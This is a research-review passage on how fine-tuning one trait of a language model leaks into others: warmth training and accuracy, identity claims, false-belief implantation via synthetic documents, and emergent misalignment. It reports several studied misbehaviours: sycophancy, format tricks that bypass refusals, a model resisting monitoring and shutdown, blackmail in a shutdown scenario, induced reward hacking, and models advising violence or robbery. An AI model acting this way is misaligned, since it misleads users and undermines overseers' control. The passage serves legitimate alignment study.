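The methods need to be substantially different. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the matrix for language models, with direct questions, paraphrases and questions in other languages as the methods. Comparing them would reveal knowledge that depends on wording or language, but all three rely on the model's answers to questions. For values, a questionnaire and a record of choices in realistic tasks are less likely to share the same error. For style, researchers could compare a classifier's results with human ratings of pairs of texts matched for content.

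To measure leakage, researchers should correlate the changes produced across many interventions, not the scores of unrelated models. Desai and colleagues note that general ability may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once, which can make different traits look like one.

Two traits can correlate because they really do occur together, not only because of measurement error. In the human questionnaires that Yang and colleagues collected, more extraverted people were also more conscientious (0.39) and less neurotic (−0.44), and similar patterns appeared in the behavioural scenarios. Warmth and eagerness to please may likewise occur together in an assistant. If they do, warmth training should change the judge's score for values and also make the assistant omit the warning from the message to the father more often. If only the judge's score changes, it is more likely that the judge responded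 to the tone.

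## Changing style and watching accuracy, identity and values

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five chat models to be warmer and then asked them questions with known answers. The warmer models made more mistakes. A judge's bias toward a warm tone matters less here than when the judge scores values, because each answer can be checked against a key.

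### Warmth training

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations covered six types of request. They included refusals so that the training would not teach the models to stop refusing. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close and supportive friend and was told to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

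To measure warmth, they used GPT-2 to compare a reply's probability after phrases such as "My friend said" with its probability after phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

The tests were TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA, MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

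The gap also depended on what else the user wrote. In some versions of each question, the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe, or both.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11 |
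| Question, a wrong belief and emotion | 12.1 |

More than half of the 11-point gap for users with a wrong belief therefore remains when users express no such belief. The warm models had become more sycophantic, but also less accurate without any pressure from users. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points seems to describe the worst-affected models and conditions, because these averages are near or below the bottom of that range.

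An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes sample answers. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were right and named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

This looks like leakage from style because the warm models otherwise seemed intact. Their scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed close to the originals', except for Llama 8B's 8.6-point drop on MMLU. They refused about as many harmful AdvBench requests as the originals did. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. A developer who checked only these three benchmarks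 would have approved four of the five models.

It is harder to tell whether the models lost knowledge. Their lower TriviaQA scores suggest that they did, but four of the models showed no such loss on MMLU. The two tests cover different subjects, and the models also answered them in different formats. They chose a lettered option on MMLU but wrote free text on TriviaQA, at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. The results are consistent with the models still having the facts but using them less reliably when writing as a friend.

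Ibrahim and colleagues suggest an explanation based on human conversation. People who want to keep a relationship friendly often soften bad news or avoid contradicting each other, so warm wording and accommodation may go together in the text that models learn from. The persona selection model would predict a similar pattern. But this explanation accounts for the sycophancy better than the extra errors on trivia, since there is no obvious reason for friendly people to know less trivia.

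### Cold replies as a control

Any fine-tuning on ShareGPT might have made the models less accurate. To check, the researchers also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies (concise, direct and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Their error rates were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and significantly lower in 79% of conditions.

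This comparison is stronger because, according to the earlier version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones instead of rewriting the originals. A model asked to change only the style of a text sometimes changes the content too. When models restyled users' messages in *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), only about three in four messages kept exactly the same request. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 warm replies by hand, but even if all 50 were sound, up to about 6% of the full set could contain mistakes. However, a fact that GPT-4o got wrong while adding warmth would probably stay wrong when it removed the warmth, so models trained on either set would learn the same mistake.

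The comparison is weaker for GPT-4o. Its cold training was unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments to the weights. This may be part of the reason the cold version lost less accuracy.

The cold control also cannot establish that warmth reduces accuracy. If fine-tuning on ShareGPT changes accuracy by D whatever the tone, and warm and cold wording add further changes of W and C, then the warm models change by D + W and the cold models by D + C. Subtracting the cold models' change from the warm models' change leaves W − C. That difference was clearly negative, so tone matters. But the result would be the same if warmth had no effect, the ShareGPT data lowered accuracy and the cold models' direct style restored it. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to measure D by training on the same conversations with no change of tone.

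### Warmth or the training data

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger ShareGPT dataset of 15,870 conversations and chose three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one copy of each model on the original replies and another on replies rewritten with the earlier study's warmth prompt. The table shows the average change across the three models, in percentage points, on three tests that both studies used.

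| Test | Original replies (D) | Warm replies (D + W) | Difference (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | +1.3 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | +0.3 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −0.3 |

On these figures, fine-tuning on ordinary ChatGPT replies lowered accuracy, and making the replies warmer lowered it hardly any further. Fine-tuning on the original replies also lowered the maths score by 14 points in Llama and 27 in DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, since the training data are conversations with several turns and the tests are mostly single questions. Harmless data could plausibly have this large an effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that five to ten steps of training on benign human-written data made GPT-4o mildly incoherent and misaligned.

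Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, though none came from TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. When the replies in these examples were warm, scores on both tests stayed the same in Llama and DeepSeek and fell by 2 and 3 points in Qwen. So training a model to give warm replies does not always make it less accurate.

Differences between the two studies would make the data matter more in the second. By a rough count, Shi and colleagues trained their models on ShareGPT for 500 steps, compared with 200 in the earlier study, and at twice the learning rate of that study's open models. Their three models were also all small. In the earlier study, only the smallest model's MMLU score fell, so fine-tuning of any kind may do more damage to small models.

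Shi and colleagues' tests were also less likely to detect the accuracy loss found in the first study, because they used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the first study's warm models had mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions. On TriviaQA, where the models wrote their own answers, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen each scored 4 points below the versions trained on original replies. This is close to the first study's 4.9-point loss, but the warm DeepSeek scored 9 points above its counterpart, so the average change was about zero. With 500 questions per model, a 4-point gap could easily be noise.

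Each item in the sycophancy test includes a profile of a user with an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, and the score is how often the model chooses the user's view. The three models already did so 94% to 96% of the time before fine-tuning, so the test had little room to show an increase. It also measures agreement with opinions, whereas the first study measured agreement with wrong answers.

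Shi and colleagues also gave Llama the earlier study's warmth instructions as a prompt, without any fine-tuning, so distribution shift in fine-tuning cannot explain the results. Llama's TruthfulQA score fell from 74.3% to 57.9% and its MedQA score from 55.0% to 42.6%. Its maths score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped it organise its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.4 on MedQA, so the effect of a warmth prompt varies a great deal.

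A prompt to be warm only in response to emotional messages avoided the losses, and Llama's TruthfulQA score rose to 79.5%. But the prompt also included an instruction never to sacrifice accuracy for warmth, so it targeted values as well as style.

Warm training may also have made the models trained on the more test-like data less honest. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. After warm training, honesty scores on MASK fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. Copies whose tone varied with the subject, such as by replying firmly to mistaken users, scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher than the warm copies. There was no copy with an unaltered tone, so D is again unknown. The ShareGPT models showed the opposite result on MASK, with the warm copies more honest than those trained on the original replies.

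The factual losses in this second experiment may have been small partly because the training did little to make the models warmer. On a five-point scale for empathy in counselling replies, warm ShareGPT training raised Llama's score by 0.81. Warm training on the test-like data raised it by only 0.14, and Qwen's score fell by 0.39.

Shi and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, not warmth, is the root cause of the drop in accuracy. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that fine-tuning small models on ShareGPT can lower accuracy by about as much as the first study attributed to warmth. The cold control still shows that tone affected accuracy in larger models. Neither study isolated the effect of warmth. Even in Shi and colleagues' comparison, a model had rewritten the warm replies but not the original ones, so the two sets may differ in more than tone. Having the same model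 rewrite the original replies in a neutral tone would remove this difference. Researchers could then test both versions in free text with users who hold wrong beliefs.

Newer models still show a related trade-off, in which a change aimed at accuracy can also affect how a model treats people. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an ordinary prompt and with one that prioritised accuracy. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight. In seven, it also made the model fail more often to validate users when validation was appropriate, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four models, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this effect in two.

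### Writing like one model and claiming to be another

Training on another model's writing style can also change which model an assistant claims to be. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong collected answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 1,000 everyday questions, removed examples that mentioned a model or company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. A base version of OLMo 3 32B, which had received no post-training, claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of replies after training on human answers and in 52.8% after training on Claude's.

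Zhong's explanation is that recent pre-training text contains many AI-written replies alongside the names of the models that wrote them, so a student can associate Claude's style with Claude's name. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger in base models with more recent training data, and students mostly named older, more widely discussed models from the teacher's family.

To test whether style was responsible, Zhong had another model rewrite Claude's answers as unformatted caveman speech, with lines such as "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro". This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three students. The third, DeepSeek V3.1, kept 28 points of its 66-point increase, so it seems to have responded to the substance of the answers too. Zhong trained each model only once, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

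The caveman test only removes a model's style, but a follow-up experiment in August 2026 replaced one model's style with another's. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 1,000 questions while imitating each of the other two. In one version, the teacher was given the name of the model to imitate, and in the other it saw three unlabelled examples of that model's answers. The researchers trained three students on each of the 12 sets of answers, which gave 36 fine-tunes.

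They also trained a classifier to identify which of the three models had written an answer, and it was right for 82% of normal answers. By this measure, imitation moved the teachers' answers 13.7 points towards the imitated model, and the students' writing on new prompts moved 10.6 points. But the students' claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points (95% interval −1.6 to 2.2). They still claimed to be the model that had actually written the answers 17.7 points more often than after training on human answers.

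The imitations were only partial, which makes the result less decisive. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still matched the student's writing most closely to the actual teacher. If the classifier's scores track its accuracy, switching from one teacher's normal answers to another's would move the score by about 73 points, from 9% to 82%. In the baseline runs, a teacher's normal answers raised claims to be that teacher by 17 points on average. If claims rose in proportion to style, a 13.7-point shift in the training answers would add only about 3 points. The interval narrowly excludes an increase of that size.

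Gemini imitating GPT-4o produced a larger style change in a test with three seeds. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT-4o, while their claims to be GPT changed by −2.5 points (95% interval −6.3 to 1.4). This is better evidence, but it also has a weakness. GPT-4o's normal answers had lowered one student's claims to be GPT by 25 points, so we might not expect an imitation to raise them.

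DeepSeek was again an exception. When it learned from Gemini imitating Claude, the balance of its identity claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28 points if Gemini had been given Claude's name and by 16 if Gemini had seen examples. The examples shifted these claims less than the name did, even though they changed DeepSeek's writing more. DeepSeek may therefore be sensitive to how a model approaches a question as well as to how the answer is worded.

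The experiment changed style without changing claimed identity, but it gives only weak evidence that the reverse can happen. When the researchers told teachers to answer as themselves, students' claims to be the teacher rose by 5.9 points, while their writing did not become significantly more recognisable. But the interval for that rise runs from −0.7 to 12.6, so it may be noise. It therefore remains possible that the identity questions are just less sensitive to small changes than the style classifier.

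Claimed identity is also not one of the four components, and it can change without a change in the model's opinions. Zhong found that a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of replies, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But the model trained on Claude's answers did not adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about Taiwan, whereas Claude hedged in all five.

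### Style-only training and safety

Even a style that suggests nothing about the speaker's character can affect safety. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests. One version of the requests asked for lists and another asked for poems. They removed replies with safety-related content from the training data, and then measured how often the model complied with harmful requests in various formats. Compliance rose sharply when the harmful request asked for the format used in training, and rose further when a larger share of the training examples used that format.

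They attribute the leakage to the model learning to associate a format with harmless requests. Adding a small amount of safety training in the matching format largely prevented it. The leakage therefore seems to be a learned exception to the model's usual refusals, since a general change in values should have raised compliance in every format.

This finding also limits what we can conclude from the refusal check in the warmth study. AdvBench consists of blunt requests, which the warm models refused about as often as before. They might refuse less often when a harmful request comes in the kind of friendly or emotional message they were trained to answer warmly.

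Swearing suggests more about a speaker than using lists does. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, published under a pseudonym, used a model to add swear words to factual answers about Wikipedia topics. Two models screened out answers in which the rewriting had introduced other problems, leaving about 2,000 for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM judge then rated many of the fine-tuned model's replies to open questions as misaligned.

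The author read the 75 lowest-rated replies and found only ten that were clearly malicious and two more that were selfish. The judge had penalised profanity despite instructions to ignore it. A copy trained on the original answers produced no malicious replies, so training on profanity probably affected more than style. All the replies seemed to the author consistent with the sort of person who swears a lot. A later note, *megasilverfist's shortform*, reports that the internal direction produced by profanity training differs from those found in other misaligned models. This would fit a different character rather than a milder version of the one in those models.

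Another possibility is that many unusual datasets cause some misalignment, regardless of the character they suggest. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* tests training on crude but harmless content and cites a 2025 experiment in which training on aesthetic preferences alone caused some misalignment.

Researchers could test this with styles that reveal less about the speaker. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) rewrites replies in German, in capital letters, and in Shakespearean and poetic styles, while leaving the users' questions unchanged. A program can check for German or capitals, so there is no need for a judge that may react to tone. However, the replies contain harmful advice, so training on them teaches the advice along with the style. Rewriting harmless advice in the same styles would be a better test. If warmth and swearing changed a model's choices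 but capital letters did not, the likely cause would be what the style implies about the speaker. If capital letters had the same effect, fine-tuning itself would be the more likely cause.

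## Changing knowledge and beliefs

The warmth studies changed how models talk and checked whether they still got their facts right. The reverse experiment changes what a model takes to be true and checks whether its style and values change too. In the invented leakage matrix, training on new medical facts left both unchanged. To test whether real models behave this way, researchers usually implant a false fact, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, because the model is unlikely to believe it beforehand.

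### Editing, unlearning and synthetic documents

The most direct method edits the weights that store a single fact. It treats a weight matrix W in one of the model's layers as a lookup table. When the model reads about baking a cake, the layer receives an activation k (the key) and returns Wk (the value), which later layers turn into "350°F". The researcher finds a value t that makes the model answer "450°F" instead, then changes W so that k returns t. The smallest change that does this is

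W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k).

This can also change other facts. If the key for baking bread is k₀, its value moves by (t − Wk)(k·k₀)/(k·k), which is zero only if the two keys are at right angles. AlphaEdit, a newer method, protects a sample of other facts. In simplified form, it uses

W′ = W + (t − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ/(k·Pk),

where P removes every direction that the protected keys occupy. Pk is then at right angles to k₀, so bread keeps its old value while cake still gets the new one. But the edit changes only what the layer returns for cake baking. It does not work out what hotter ovens would mean for kitchen safety.

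Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model. A common method trains the model to make certain passages less probable, while ordinary training on other text preserves its other knowledge. A lower score on questions about those passages does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because the model may only have learned not to state it. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions a different approach, overwriting dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. It also cites evidence that targeted edits can change behaviour well outside their intended target.

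Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented documents that treat a false fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began by describing, over several paragraphs, a world in which the fact holds. The description has to settle awkward consequences, such as whether the Earth's year is still the same length if gravity follows an inverse cube law. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and proposed ideas for each type. It then wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.

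Next, the researchers put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two steps, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. The model can learn to predict the fact only when the tag is present. Finally, they trained a LoRA adapter for a finished chat model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

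The documents have an advantage for dissociation experiments because they contain no conversations between a user and an Assistant, and therefore give the model no examples of how the Assistant should talk or what it should choose. Warm replies and false facts in chat form would provide such examples.

### Stating a fact and relying on it

A model that answers "450°F" may only be repeating its training data, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether models also use an implanted fact, defend it, and represent it internally as they represent true statements. They implanted 24 false facts and compared document training with AlphaEdit and prompting. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective.

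Some tasks tested whether a model would use an implanted fact that the task depended on but never mentioned. The cake model had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Prompted and document-trained models both tended to apply the implanted facts. Models edited with AlphaEdit often learned one consequence of a fact without forming a coherent belief.

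To test whether models would defend the false facts, the researchers told them, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked them to answer from first principles. They also asked models to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns. Document-trained models usually kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it, while prompted models often gave it up. Extra reasoning made little difference in a document-trained Qwen3 32B, even when it was prompted to look for contradictions.

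The results depended on how plausible the fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | After document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Belief survived challenges, but the original model often found these facts plausible too |
| Earlier event | A golfer turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022 | Belief usually survived challenges |
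| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Belief usually survived challenges |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Model often used the fact but rejected it under some challenges |

These results exclude replies that the judge found ambiguous, so a model that gave vague answers when challenged could look as firm as one that defended the fact.

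For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that runs on the model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. After both prompting and document training, the probe tended to classify the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. But prompted models abandoned the implanted facts when challenged. The probe therefore seems to detect what a model currently treats as true, which may not be what it would maintain under challenge.

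Researchers trained a stricter probe on other implanted facts, both true and false, and then tested it on a fact it had not seen. It identified most of the false facts. The ones it missed had all been implanted through document training. They were every event dated after the model's training data and three of the five earlier events. The model does not necessarily disbelieve the facts that the probe identified, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have responded partly to that.

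The gravity model shows a dissociation within belief. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Højmark and Scheurer at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, often saw the opposite. Their models could recall an implanted fact when asked but did not act on it during a task (*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, 2026).

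Together, the two results resemble a double dissociation between stating a fact and relying on it, although the models, facts and tests all differed. A simpler explanation is that a trained model retains both the old fact and the new one, and the context determines which it uses. In line with this, Højmark and Scheurer got models to use a fact more often by writing documents closer to the subject of the task. For example, they suggest that a document about European regulators' general preference for cautious programming may not affect how a model rewrites TypeScript code, while one about what those regulators require in TypeScript might.

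*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. If so, a single belief score depends heavily on which tendencies it includes. A leakage matrix should at least separate what the model states, what it maintains when challenged and what it acts on.

### Facts placed in the prompt

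Document training requires a new model for each set of facts. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on the same kind of synthetic documents, but the documents covered many facts, and each one followed a tag containing its fact. They then tested the model on facts that were not in the training data.

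The belief rate counts a reply only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as the source, even in the model's reasoning, because a model that writes "the provided facts state" may only be following an instruction. On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the original model kept to it in 0.6% of conversations and a trained one in 47%. Models trained on documents about that one fact resisted such challenges better than this trained model.

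After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It seems to have mostly learned to follow the tag, so the method may not work on stronger models.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that acted on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the share of conversations in which Qwen3-8B maintained the fact to 55%. But the reward was almost the same as this measure of belief, so the model may have learned to hide the fact's source without believing the fact more.

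To check, they used a method called a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "wrong". Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per position for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After document training, but before any reinforcement learning, the average for false facts was 0.013.

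This suggests the model no longer registered the facts as false. But the training also lowered the count for a separate set of false statements, which were in the system prompt with no tag around them, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The trained models may have become less sceptical of system prompts in general, which would mean the training leaked into other beliefs.

Researchers measuring honesty also need to know whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model that contradicts its earlier statement may not be lying, because the new prompt may have changed its beliefs. They also use an item from MASK to question whether a model given a fictional scenario is deceiving anyone or playing its assigned role. The lower MASK scores of some warm models could therefore reflect changes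 in beliefs or in willingness to play a role, as well as changes in honesty.

### Leakage into general knowledge and style

Implanting one false fact in a model can make it more likely to classify invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability of each answer. The invented things included a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. For these, the original Qwen3-8B gave the answer "real" an average probability of 0.8%. In 25 models that had each learned a single false fact from synthetic documents, the average was 34.3%.

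The models seem to have learned that unfamiliar names probably refer to real things. They did not simply become more likely to answer "real", because the figure for well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts, rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%. Their scores on MMLU and two other benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's. The model trained to believe facts in the tag changed less, giving the invented things an average of 11.6%.

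Højmark and Scheurer also saw changes in format. Some models finished an answer and then trailed off into random text or text resembling a web document. This happened in 2% to 10% of gpt-oss-120b's replies but almost never in Kimi K2.5's. When the researchers put prompts from their tests before the training documents, some models' entire replies resembled web documents. In a discussion of the post, one of the researchers added that some trained models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A model that has partly lost the ability to end a reply properly will also score lower on tests of tone, even if its usual tone has not changed.

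Narrow training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly trained models, 20 of which had learned false facts from documents. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). When they added this difference to the trained model's activations while it answered everyday requests, its replies began to resemble its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false baking facts produced something like a recipe.

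An AI agent that knew nothing about the training then received these results. After asking the models at most five questions, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39% of them with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always making baking-related words more likely. To test this, they took the direction in which the trained model's activations differed from the original model's, and replaced the trained model's values along it with the original's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

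These traces could affect tests of style or values, even though they are not themselves changes in either. For example, a permanent bias towards scientific baking manuals might make replies more technical. Comparison with a control model trained on the same number of accurate documents about baking would show whether the false belief was the cause.

Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the traces. Even one web page for every ten synthetic documents reduced them considerably, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But mixing also weakened the implanted belief in Llama 3.2 1B. Højmark and Scheurer faced the same trade-off and left out the web pages in some experiments because they wanted models to use the facts during tasks. Training that makes a model act on a belief more reliably may therefore also leave more traces.

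### A changed belief or changed values

A false belief can change a model's choices without changing its values. Suppose a researcher trains a model on documents that claim amoxicillin cures flu, then asks it to write a cheerful message to a father who took leftover antibiotics for flu. The original model included a warning, but the trained model leaves it out. The false belief alone may explain the omission, with the model giving as much weight to the father's health as before. Alternatively, the training may have led the model to put his happiness ahead of his health.

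A simple calculation shows why the message alone cannot settle this. Let p be the probability, according to the model, that antibiotics do nothing for flu. Let B be the benefit to the father's health of a warning if that is true, C the disappointment the warning causes, and w the weight the model gives to his health relative to his happiness. The model includes the warning if

w × p × B > C.

The table uses made-up values, B = 10 and C = 2. The last column shows what happens if the researcher adds, "Assume that antibiotics have no effect on flu", which sets p to 1.

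| Model | w | p | w × p × B | Warning? | Warning under the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Changed belief | 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Changed values | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | No | No |

The second model's choice changed because it drew a legitimate inference from a false belief. Its priorities stayed the same, so this is not leakage into values. The third model's priorities changed, and it would also leave out warnings on subjects the documents never mentioned.

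The added assumption works only if the model accepts it. Document-trained models often stick to an implanted fact when told to disregard it, and a model that did so here would wrongly appear to have changed its values. The researcher should therefore ask in the same conversation whether the amoxicillin helped. It would also be worth testing a case that the false fact does not affect, such as a father who is proud of having stopped his blood pressure tablets. Smith and colleagues recommend similar comparisons, in which researchers change what a model believes about a situation and see whether its actions change too.

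One experiment on a model's beliefs about itself shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, fine-tuned it on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They tested 20 preferences that did not appear in the training data. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and a desire for more autonomy, and sometimes objected to people monitoring its reasoning. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It made these changes openly and remained helpful, even with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences.

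A commenter on the post argued that most of these preferences follow from the model's belief that it is conscious. People widely think that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, so a model that shares this view and comes to believe it is conscious should want protection, even if its values have not changed. One of the study's comparisons supports this. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, without changing its weights, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions, and by much more.

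But a model instructed to act as a conscious AI may also imitate conscious AIs from fiction, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the belief. The fine-tuned model also expressed more empathy towards humans, which does not obviously follow from being conscious and may reflect a broader change of character. A more direct test would be to tell the fine-tuned model to assume it is not conscious, then ask it about shutdown. If its objections disappeared, they probably depended on the belief. Most of the evidence also comes from the model's descriptions of itself rather than its behaviour.

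Beliefs about the assistant can also change its conduct without giving it any new reason to act. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking. In these preliminary experiments, the training could make reward hacking more or less common.

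The persona selection model explains the increase in cheating better than an inference about consequences does. Documents saying that Claude often cheats are evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, but they do not make cheating more useful for doing the task properly. Developers can use this effect deliberately. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash good principles partly through documents about the assistant. Facts about the assistant should therefore have their own row in a leakage matrix, separate from facts about cakes or gravity.

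Political training is harder to interpret because political opinions combine beliefs with values. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that after training on liberal or conservative conversations, models' views shifted less on questions further from the training data, but the training still affected their results on a test of gender bias. A change in either beliefs or values could have caused this effect.

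Sutradhar and Roger found a change in behaviour that no implanted belief seems to explain. They tested models in the role of a company's email assistant, where the model is given information that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 121 of 240 runs. After the full training to believe facts in its prompt, including reinforcement learning, it did so in 33 of 240. The training facts covered subjects such as films, chemistry and geography, which have no bearing on whether blackmail is acceptable. The model's values may have changed, or the extra training may have altered its behaviour in some other way. Training another version in the same way on true facts alone could show whether the false facts contributed to the change.

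The experiments also compared facts with goals in the trained model. Telling the model in the system prompt that its primary goal was to achieve results without worrying about ethics raised blackmail from 11 to 23 of 60 runs. With the same goal in the tag, as a fact about the assistant, the model blackmailed in 14 of 60 runs. Telling the model that the situation was real made no clear difference, wherever that fact was placed. But the experiments could not show whether the model believed what it read about its situation, so a firmly held belief might still have changed its behavior.

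## Changing values and character

In the best-known case of fine-tuning that changed a model's values, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in early 2025 on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security holes. When they asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended violence as a quick way to get money or argued for wiping out humanity. This was the first reported example of emergent misalignment.

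### Insecure code and wrong advice

Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open questions, and an LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after the training and almost never before it.

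Training a model on wrong advice has the same effect as training it on insecure code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions, for the same amount of time, did not. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten ways to make money fast. The original model's first suggestion is freelance work, while a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggests robbing a bank.

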